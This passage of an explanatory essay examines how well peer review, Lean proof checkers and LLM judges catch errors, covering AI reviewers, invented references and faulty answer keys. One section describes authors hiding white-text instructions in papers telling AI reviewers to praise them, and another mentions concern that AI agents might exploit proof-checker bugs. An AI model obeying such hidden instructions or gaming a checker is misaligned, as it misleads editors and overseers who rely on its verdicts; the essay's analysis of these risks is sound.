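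Two committees can disagree in this way without either making an error, because they can agree that a paper is sound but differ over whether it is interesting enough for one of a limited number of places. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have been either accepted or rejected.

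In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the other had found a fatal flaw. These were only 2% of the 203 split decisions, so most of the disagreement seems to have been about merit. But this count excludes flaws that both committees missed, and there may be many of those if referees miss most errors.

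Even perfect agreement would not have proved the committees right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree completely by accepting the papers with the most references. They also compared scores with later citations, a rough measure of influence. Scores had no significant relation to citations among accepted papers (a correlation of 0.05), but rejected papers with higher scores tended to be cited more. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

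An older experiment suggests that an author's affiliation can also affect the verdict. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts how Peters and Ceci, in 1982, resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented obscure ones. Only three of 38 editors and referees noticed. The journals rejected eight of the nine articles that went on to review, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The experiment doesn't show whether the original referees missed those flaws or the new ones were too harsh. It also had no control group that kept the prestigious affiliations, so the effect of prestige can't be separated from the ordinary randomness that NeurIPS measured.

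### Padded reviews

Conferences that want to reward careful referees need someone to judge their reviews. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested whether length alone affects those judgements. They took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and lengthened them without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 experienced referees and area chairs, none of whom had handled the papers, to rate either an original or a padded review.

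The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Among the individual criteria, coverage rose the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padding added no new claims. In the experiments on political persuasion, by contrast, length seemed to work mainly by making room for more claims.

Authors also rated reviews that recommended rejecting their paper 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it, after the researchers controlled for length and other differences. A referee rewarded for high ratings could therefore earn them by writing long, favourable reviews, much as a model learns to exploit its raters' errors. The bias also weakens research on peer review, because many studies, including most in the Cochrane review, measure a reform's success by people's ratings of the resulting reviews.

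### Human and AI reviewers of the same papers

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues published a more detailed comparison of individual criticisms rather than whole reviews. They divided the journals' own referee reports on the 82 papers into separate points and had three AI agents, based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, review the same manuscripts. The agents could open the supplementary files and code and search the web, but the researchers blocked the publishers' sites to keep the agents from finding the published papers or reviews. In 469 hours of work, 45 scientists with matching expertise judged whether each of 2,960 points was correct, how much it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

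The scientists also picked out the best and worst human referee for each paper. The last column of the table gives the share of points that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
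| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human referee, but their correct criticisms mattered more. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat that referee, and the other two models did not differ significantly from the referee.

The limit of five points per paper favours the AI reviewers in this comparison. Human referees made nearly nine on average and had no reason to leave out small ones, such as typing errors, which lower a referee's average score without making the review less useful. Over all the papers, the best humans' points received 544 ratings that met all three standards, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2 and 244 for the worst humans. However, newer models have since replaced all three AI reviewers.

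The scientists' verdicts are also an uncertain standard for correctness. When two of them judged the same point, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they judged nearly all points correct.

The scientists' comments suggest that AI reviewers were more diligent than human reviewers about statistics, code and consistency between sections. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the published algorithm and code, and found that readers could not tell which version the authors had used. No other reviewer of that paper had noticed the problem.

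The AI reviewers' most common fault was not knowing what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce the analysis, but researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep such material internal and nobody expects them to release it. The models also complained that papers lacked material they in fact contained. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript described the correction over several lines and included an equation for it.

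Only about 26% of one human referee's points had a counterpart in another's report on the same paper. If referees worked independently and all points were equally easy to find, each referee would find about 26% of them. That is close to the 30% in the *BMJ* trial, although many of the points in this study were matters of opinion.

A single AI reviewer matched about as many of a human referee's points as another human did, so it could replace one member of a panel without much loss of variety. Replacing the whole panel would lose more, because two AI reviewers made the same point about six times as often as two humans did, and three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the points that human referees had made. No human referee made about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points, and 82% of those were correct.

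The study does not give a false acceptance rate for either kind of reviewer. The papers had no planted errors, and journals eventually published all of them, so the study shows how good the criticisms were but not how many serious flaws everyone missed.

### References that do not exist

Referees have recently let through many invented references, although anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Language models invent references easily because plausible titles, author lists and journal names follow familiar patterns. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text, had found them by scanning 4,841 of the accepted papers, and its staff had checked each of the 100 by hand. Three to five referees had read each of the 53 papers, including one with a reference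 that listed its author as "Firstname Lastname".

Others were harder to spot. Some credited real authors with a paper they had not written. A few gave a working link to a different paper, so a referee who clicked it without reading the title would have been reassured.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.3% to 2.6% of papers. At the latest conference, in late 2025, the share was 3.7%. These are minimum figures because the researchers checked by hand only references that mentioned certain sources and matched no title in their databases.

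The median paper cited 39 works, and most of the affected papers seemed to contain only one or two invented references. If one of 39 references is invented, a referee who looks up five at random has a 13% chance of catching it, and three such referees working independently have a 34% chance. A program can look up all 39, which is why both studies recommend automatic checks.

An invented reference in an accepted paper is good evidence that no referee looked it up, and perhaps that the authors did not either. It does not show that the paper's results are wrong, or prove that the authors used a language model carelessly. Sakai and colleagues note that such entries can come from reference managers and search engines, and Ansari traced one to an early version of another paper.

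### Instructions hidden in papers

Authors can also exploit a referee who relies on an AI model. They add an instruction, in white type or tiny letters, for any language model to give the paper a favourable review. A person reading the page will not see it, but a model that receives the file as text will read it and may follow it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding such instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a server that moderates submissions but does not peer review them.

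Hidden text that tells an AI model to praise a paper works only if the referee passes on the model's verdict. The editor then sees a report under a human name and has no reason to suspect anything. If the referee reads the paper first and forms her own view, a strangely enthusiastic AI review may make her suspicious. The hidden text found in papers shows that authors tried this, but not that it got any paper accepted.

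Conferences have also begun to use AI reviewers officially. According to Kim and colleagues, the AI conference AAAI used them on all 22,977 main-track submissions for its 2026 meeting. An organiser who runs the model can first search every file for invisible text, which a referee working alone is unlikely to do.

### More papers to review

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,122 in 2021 and 21,575 in 2025. At three reviews per paper, the 2025 submissions required about 65,000 reviews. Sakai and colleagues write that conferences have lowered the qualifications they ask of referees, and that referees often have to judge many papers on unfamiliar topics in limited time.

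Conference organisers have started to limit how many papers authors can submit. Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for major language-processing conferences, has capped each author at 20 submissions, at most five of them as first author, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). Some of the reviewing load comes from authors who submit the same work more than once. The organisers of AAAI's 2026 conference rejected 141 papers for this reason, according to *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (Wagstaff and Biswas, 2026). Exact copies are easy to find, but authors now more often describe the same contribution in different words, and a person needs a long time to establish that two such papers are the same work.

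The reviewing load probably makes reviews worse, but the evidence is thin. In 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter, less confident and more generous, which fits the idea that hurried referees become lenient. However, the committees in 2021 agreed with each other about as well as those in 2014, although submissions had increased more than fivefold. Submissions have more than doubled since 2021, and nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale.

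### Was peer review meant to certify correctness?

Defenders of peer review reply that referees were always meant to advise editors on what to publish and help authors improve their papers, not to guarantee that the papers are right. On this view, other scientists find the errors later by using and repeating the work.

The evidence supports much of this as a description. The NeurIPS committees disagreed mostly about merit, and the conference's review form allowed referees to recommend acceptance without checking the mathematics. Referees in the study by Kim and colleagues made many correct and useful criticisms. Cortes and Lawrence think the subjective part of reviewing is worth keeping, and suggest giving less weight to where a researcher has published.

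The defence is less convincing for missed errors, because most guidelines ask referees to assess whether the work is sound. The *BMJ* referees missed about 70% of the major errors in papers they were reviewing for such problems. According to *Publishing Without Journals*, Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ* and one of the researchers in that trial, concluded that peer review is largely a lottery and poor at detecting error or fraud.

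If the defence is right, readers should not treat acceptance as strong evidence of correctness. As a rough calculation, suppose a conference accepts a quarter of sound papers, choosing among them by taste. A paper with one decisive error faces the same choice, but is also rejected if any of three referees finds the error, and each has a 30% chance of finding it. All three miss it 34% of the time, so the conference accepts about 8.6% of such papers. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 0.25/0.086, or about 2.9, hardly more than the 2.7 for the lenient judge in the leap-year section's worked example. If 80% of submissions are sound, about 92% of accepted papers are.

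The factor stays at 2.9 even if the conference accepts only one sound paper in twenty, because taste removes sound and flawed papers in the same proportion. Acceptance by a more selective venue is better evidence of correctness only if its referees check more carefully, or if the qualities they favour are more common in correct papers. Some journals, such as *PLOS One*, ask referees to judge technical soundness and leave importance to readers. That removes the randomness due to taste, but does not make referees any more likely to find errors.

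## Refereeing AI-written proofs with and without a proof checker

Mathematics offers the clearest comparison between human and machine checking because experts and a program can judge the same claim. A proof should contain everything a reader needs to check it, whereas a referee of a biology paper has to take the experiments on trust. A computer can also check the proof once someone has translated it into a language with exact rules.

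*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the program mathematicians use most for this. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). A person accepts this at a glance, but Lean also needs the rule that turns 2k + 2m into 2(k + m), which it can take from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. The proof covers every pair of even numbers, whereas a unit test could try only some of them.

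When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, so its false acceptance rate, f, is close to zero for a given formal statement. But Lean cannot accept proofs as mathematicians normally write them, in ordinary language with many steps left out. A referee fills in those steps herself, so she can accept a correct proof that skips details, but she sometimes accepts a wrong one too. Her approval means that the argument convinced an expert at the depth she read it, and often also that she thinks the result is new and worth publishing.

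### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and its referees did not certify that all of it was correct. Hales and others then spent about 20 work-years producing a formal proof of about 500,000 lines, which removed the doubt.

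Few results could justify that much work, so refereeing remained the normal check. AI has since made the translation far easier. Hales reports that in 2026 Anthropic's system wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The number of lines is a poor measure of the work, though, because in another AI project people later cut a proof from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

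### A wrong proof that looked right

Human readers judged most of the AI-written proofs in the First Proof project without a proof checker. Eleven mathematicians started the project in February 2026 to test AI systems on research problems whose solutions they had not published. In the organisers' own trials, the models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

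OpenAI also tried the problems with an unreleased model and consulted experts about the results. On February 14 its chief scientist said that six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five. The company had thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

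OpenAI's process could have caused the selection effects that arise when a producer keeps the most convincing of several answers. For some problems, people at OpenAI picked the best of a few attempts, and for some they also asked the model to expand or clarify parts of the proof after hearing from experts. OpenAI does not report whether it did either for problem 2, so the mistake may have been an ordinary misjudgement.

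### Thirty referees, 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled round in June. The organisers ran four AI systems on ten new problems without human help. A technical fault prevented one solution, which left 39. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three of 30 expert referees, who met at Harvard for two days.

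Referees could rate a solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. A gap in a proof called for only a minor revision if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to check the fix. Solutions that needed only minor revisions passed. Bad writing or missing citations could not lower a correct proof's rating below minor revisions. The editors then settled on one verdict for each solution.

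| System | Cost of running it | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | $3,186 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | $4,799 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | $117 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | $1,014 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. ChatGPT's solutions cost about $12 each, which was cheap compared with assembling experts to read them. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the grading "a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

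The referees seem to have agreed much more often than the NeurIPS committees did. According to the editors' summaries, the referees who made a recommendation all made the same one for 22 solutions, and there was a clear difference of opinion on two. The summaries do not include each referee's recommendation for the other 15, so there may have been more disagreements. On one solution to problem 1, a referee wanted minor revisions and another thought it essentially flawless. On one solution to problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The editors chose the stricter verdict both times, but neither choice affected whether the solution passed.

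Proofs may be easier to agree on than other papers because the referees were told to put correctness first. They could also compare the AI's argument with a known human solution and ask each other for clarification, which journal referees usually can't do. Some of the failed solutions also included a statement that they were incomplete.

The experiment used the referees' opinions as the gold labels, so it cannot measure their false acceptance rate. One referee rated a solution to problem 6 essentially flawless but wrote that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

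### Detailed where the proof is easy

The solutions often contained detailed proofs of routine steps but rushed treatments of the hardest ones. One that passed included an explanation that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. A rejected solution to problem 8 was clear until the crucial step, which was covered by a vague paragraph about standard arguments, with citations to important works unrelated to the claim.

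For problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. ChatGPT made a less obvious error in problem 5, where it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning with negligible exceptions. Dealing with those exceptions was the problem's main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the mistake.

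This pattern is most dangerous for a referee who doesn't know which steps are hard. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, one of them unsupported, and she has time to check 20 chosen at random. She has a 20% chance of checking the unsupported step. If the producer spells out the routine parts until there are 200 steps, her chance falls to 10%, although the proof now looks more careful. The padding doesn't affect an expert who goes straight to the hard step.

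Lean would reject an appeal to "standard arguments" because it requires every step. Authors can mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but a program can find every use of it. With a machine check, authors therefore no longer benefit from giving details only where it is easy.

### An objection to a formula nobody wrote

Referees can also reject correct work. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results written by an AI model, with formal proofs in Lean. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki examined the printed argument for one of them, about playing many quantum games in parallel, and reported that a condition seemed to be reversed.

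The condition concerned the average probability of failure over the remaining games:

average of P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an objection that reviewers made to a formula that was not in OpenAI's manuscript. The manuscript's formula was about W̄, the event that W does not happen. W stands for success, so W̄ is failure. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewers read a formula about success. Their objection to that formula was plausible and could even have supported a counterexample to it. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

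The formal proof alone could not have settled whether the printed condition was right, because Lean checks the formal proof, and the printed version can still contain a slip that the formal one does not. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) relies on the Lean proof of a result from another OpenAI manuscript instead of the manuscript's text.

Sienicki and Sienicki also reviewed 18 reports on the ten results and found no confirmed error in a main result that had survived scrutiny. However, the reports differ in depth, and some checked only parts of an argument. Two reports on the proof of a geometric inequality found no mistake, but one recommended minor revisions and the other major ones, because some steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki had contributed to the reports, so their audit is not independent.

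### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in a day

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about how prime numbers are distributed. He produced it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading ten pages every working day would need about 100 years to finish.

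The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. They used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof met each of them:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
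2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel, the small program that has to accept every step, approved it, and so did several other checkers written in different programming languages.

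On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the same hypothesis. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Anyone assessing those reports has to check each objection against the text, whereas nobody needed to follow Alpöge's argument to establish that it was correct.

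A sound proof checker also protects against repeated attempts, which can eventually get a wrong answer past a human judge. A producer could submit a million wrong proofs and none would pass. But if the checker has a bug, a producer that finds it can exploit it again and again.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that discoveries of such bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug when it could not find a real proof, but Breitner has not seen an agent do so without being asked.

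Using several checkers gives little protection against a flaw in the logic they all implement. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, addresses this with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran con-leche and a similar checker on the Riemann proof, using an exported file that could not execute any malicious code hidden in the original.

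### Did the computer check the right theorem?

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard's example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is worse. Suppose someone accidentally added the condition a < 0. No natural number is below zero, so the statement would be vacuously true, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

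An expert can spot such errors in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof rules out most mistakes that make a statement false, but it is much weaker evidence against mistakes that make it too easy to prove.

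Sometimes the code does not state the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counted about 38 (13%) where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean code meant the main theorem was proved would be mistaken in those cases. Lean code is still valuable where it covers the result. Three papers from the same release, none of which had Lean code, were retracted because of a sign error.

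OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows how much work checking a statement can take. The theory describes the forces inside atomic nuclei, and the proof establishes that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five experts examined the proof, and on November 3 they were comparing its formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

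In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues report that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak, because it did not establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The computer check was correct, but someone who knew the physics had to notice that the theorem proved less than OpenAI had claimed.

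The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of it more than a year before the proof. Experts could examine that statement in the meantime, and a producer could not choose a more convenient version afterwards.

The Yang–Mills committee kept OpenAI's material private during its review, which drew criticism. Its members argue that a short delay is useful because the proof can then appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. They also concluded that a group should not set such a policy for itself. On November 25 they released the remaining material, marked as unassessed.

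### Credit and understanding

The committee also faulted OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier work that the construction builds on. A proof checker cannot detect this, because a theorem's validity does not depend on who had the idea.

First Proof had the same problem. All three passing solutions to problem 2 closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One reused his terminology and labels without citing him, and Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected it immediately. Another cited older papers on the subject but not his. Both passed because the mathematics was right. Referees who knew Schwartz's paper well could easily notice the copying, but a referee from a neighbouring field might have taken the ideas as new.

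A result can also be correct without being important or as new as its authors suggest. Reviewers of another of OpenAI's ten August results, about the complexity of a matrix function called the permanent, thought the proof was very likely right. They wanted the text to make clear that the general methods already existed and that what was new was applying them to this case. OpenAI's September announcement that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, led to another dispute over credit. Smithsonian Magazine reports that two human researchers were already working on the problem when OpenAI assigned it to its agents.

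Mathematicians also want to know why a proof works. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, by a researcher whose earlier paper was the starting point for OpenAI's proof about quantum games, guesses that checking the calculations might take an afternoon. That check would still not explain why anyone would have thought to try the approach, or what else it could prove.

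## How human errors enter model-graded evaluation

In the second round of First Proof, 30 experts needed two days to grade 39 proofs. A company comparing versions of a model may need verdicts on many thousands of answers, so it often uses an LLM judge. People still set the standard for the judge by writing the answer key, labeling the examples it learns from, or grading a sample of answers to check whether it can be trusted.

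Suppose the person writing an answer key wrongly lists 1900 as a leap year. An LLM judge that compares answers with the key will mark every correct answer to that question wrong. If the same mistake is in its training data, the judge may learn the faulty rule and apply it to 1800 and 2100 too. The mistake does harm even if developers use the labels only to choose between judges, because a judge that grades the answer correctly loses a point and one that repeats the mistake gains one. The chosen judge then grades every later answer, and probably nobody rechecks the original label.

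### Agreement corrected for chance

Developers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, since two judges who accept nearly everything will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which two judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two judges.

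*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026), an audit of medical AI, replayed 300 patient cases step by step. At each step, an AI system chose tests and treatments using only what doctors could have known by then. An LLM judge rated the harm each decision could have done, and clinicians rated a sample. The judge called 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe and the clinicians 23.5%, and agreement between them (κ) was 0.21. The rest of this table follows from those three figures, scaled to 1,000 decisions.

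| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge: unsafe | 170 | 330 | 500 |
| LLM judge: not unsafe | 65 | 435 | 500 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

The judge and the clinicians agree on 170 + 435 = 605 decisions, so pₒ is 0.605. By chance, both would label a decision "unsafe" 0.5 × 0.235 = 11.75% of the time and "not unsafe" 0.5 × 0.765 = 38.25% of the time, so pₑ is 0.5. This gives κ = 0.105/0.5 = 0.21. By the clinicians' standard, the judge wrongly flagged 330 decisions as unsafe and missed 65 of the 235 unsafe ones (28%).

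The result depended on which LLM was the judge. In a subsample of cases that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, the main judge found a potentially unsafe decision along the way in about 97% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol in 74.5% and GLM-4.7-Flash in 60.0%.

### How firm the clinicians' labels were

In a pilot study for the audit, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 decisions, each of which the LLM judge had flagged as the first error in a case. They agreed only weakly about which decisions were really errors (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28), less about which could do moderate or severe harm (0.16), and hardly at all about which were unacceptable (0.04). If the annotators had answered yes half the time on each question, two of them picked at random would have agreed 64% of the time on whether there was an error and 52% of the time on whether the decision was unacceptable, compared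 with 50% by chance.

The pilot may understate how well clinicians agree in general, because the LLM judge had already labeled all 50 decisions wrong, and κ tends to be low when a sample contains few clear contrasts. But agreement was also weak in the main study, where three annotators rated each decision. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 for whether decisions were clinically valid and 0.23 for harm.

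For the gold label, the researchers used the median of the three ratings, or a senior physician's verdict if the three were far apart. By this standard, only 84 of 150 errors flagged by the LLM judge needed correcting. A different group of clinicians might have confirmed a different number, because clinicians disagree about which omissions count and where moderate harm begins. A low κ between clinicians and an LLM judge can't show which of the two is wrong.

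### When high agreement is a bad sign

High agreement between an LLM judge and human labelers can also mislead, because the judge can learn the labelers' errors. Hosking and colleagues found that human raters report too few errors in assertive texts. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are correct, and labelers accept all of those plus 150 wrong ones that sound confident. If an LLM judge trained on these labels reproduces every verdict, its κ with the labelers is 1, but it accepts 30% of the wrong answers.

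A judge that made no errors would disagree with the labelers on those 150 answers. Its pₒ would be 0.85 and its κ only 0.70, so developers who select for agreement would reject it. They need some evidence that doesn't depend on the labelers' impressions, such as the result of running a program.

### Close agreement on competition proofs

Experts and LLM judges seem to agree much more closely on mathematics. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro for 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Across 14 models, the grader's average marks correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier half of the problems and 0.93 on the harder half. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the harder half was 0.87.

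These correlations are between averages over 30 problems, and averaging makes random grading errors about 5.5 times smaller (√30). The 14 models also scored from 3% to 66% on the harder problems, so even a rough grader could have put them in nearly the right order. Grading every proof too generously by the same amount doesn't lower the correlation either, so a grader that added one point to every proof would still have a correlation of 1.

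Agreement on individual proofs was much lower. When models sorted single proofs into four categories without a reference solution or guidelines, the best of the five tested chose the experts' category 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The grader with guidelines sometimes missed errors in the overall logic or marked down correct proofs that took an unusual route. Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human graders. Newer models probably do better.

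University-level proofs were harder for LLM judges to grade. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading five models' proofs for 272 problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while the most generous LLM judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%. Even if Maverick passed every proof the experts passed, it must also have passed at least about 70% of the proofs they failed (22.5 of every 32.3). Other judges inflated marks less, some not noticeably.

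LLM judges and human graders agree almost perfectly on problems with short final answers. In experiments by Luong and colleagues, they gave the same verdict on 791 of 800 answers, for a κ of 0.98. But the LLM judge only had to decide whether an answer matched the key, so this agreement is no evidence that the key is right.

### Wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that AI companies often use to compare their models. Its reviewer instructions, printed in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), gave an estimate of three to five minutes per question. Reviewers were to check that the answer made sense, but could skip this check if they lacked the knowledge or would need more than five minutes to solve the problem.

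They also had to discard any exact-answer question that a model had answered correctly. This rule keeps the exam difficult, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The rule leaves 190 sound questions. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones also remain, because a model's correct answer doesn't match the key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% without any new mistakes by reviewers.

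The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published literature and found that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading. The exam's creators then checked a health-related subset themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single expert's disagreement counted.

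The most thorough correction so far is *HLE-Verified* (2026), in which Zhai, Wang and colleagues approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the revisions changed only the accompanying explanation, not the answer key. One question with a wrong key describes a method in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The task is to give the acceptance rate when the same model fills both roles. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but the key gave a value below 1 on the grounds that different computing routines on the same kind of chip can produce slightly different numbers.

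Eight leading models scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam. On the questions where the wording or the answer had changed, they gained 30 to 40 points. If their scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions would make up about a quarter of the text-only questions.

The errors affected some models more than others. On the changed questions, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 19.0% to 14.4% under the old key, but trailed it 48.9% to 52.5% after the corrections. Over the whole exam, Gemini's lead shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

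The new key may have its own bias. The researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, and they used answers from several language models to help decide which questions looked faulty. Experts made the final decisions, but this method is better at finding wrong keys that models disagree with than wrong keys that match a mistake the models share. *Beyond Accuracy: A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same limit. It rechecked exam questions that no more than one model had answered correctly, so it would have missed a wrong key that most models agreed with. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam.

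### Rankings built from votes

Some evaluations, such as Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), have no answer key. Visitors to Arena vote between two unnamed models, and the site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that RLHF developers also use to turn preferences into rewards. In this formula, one model's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their scores, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes. The formula can therefore rank two models that have never been compared directly, using their results against shared opponents.

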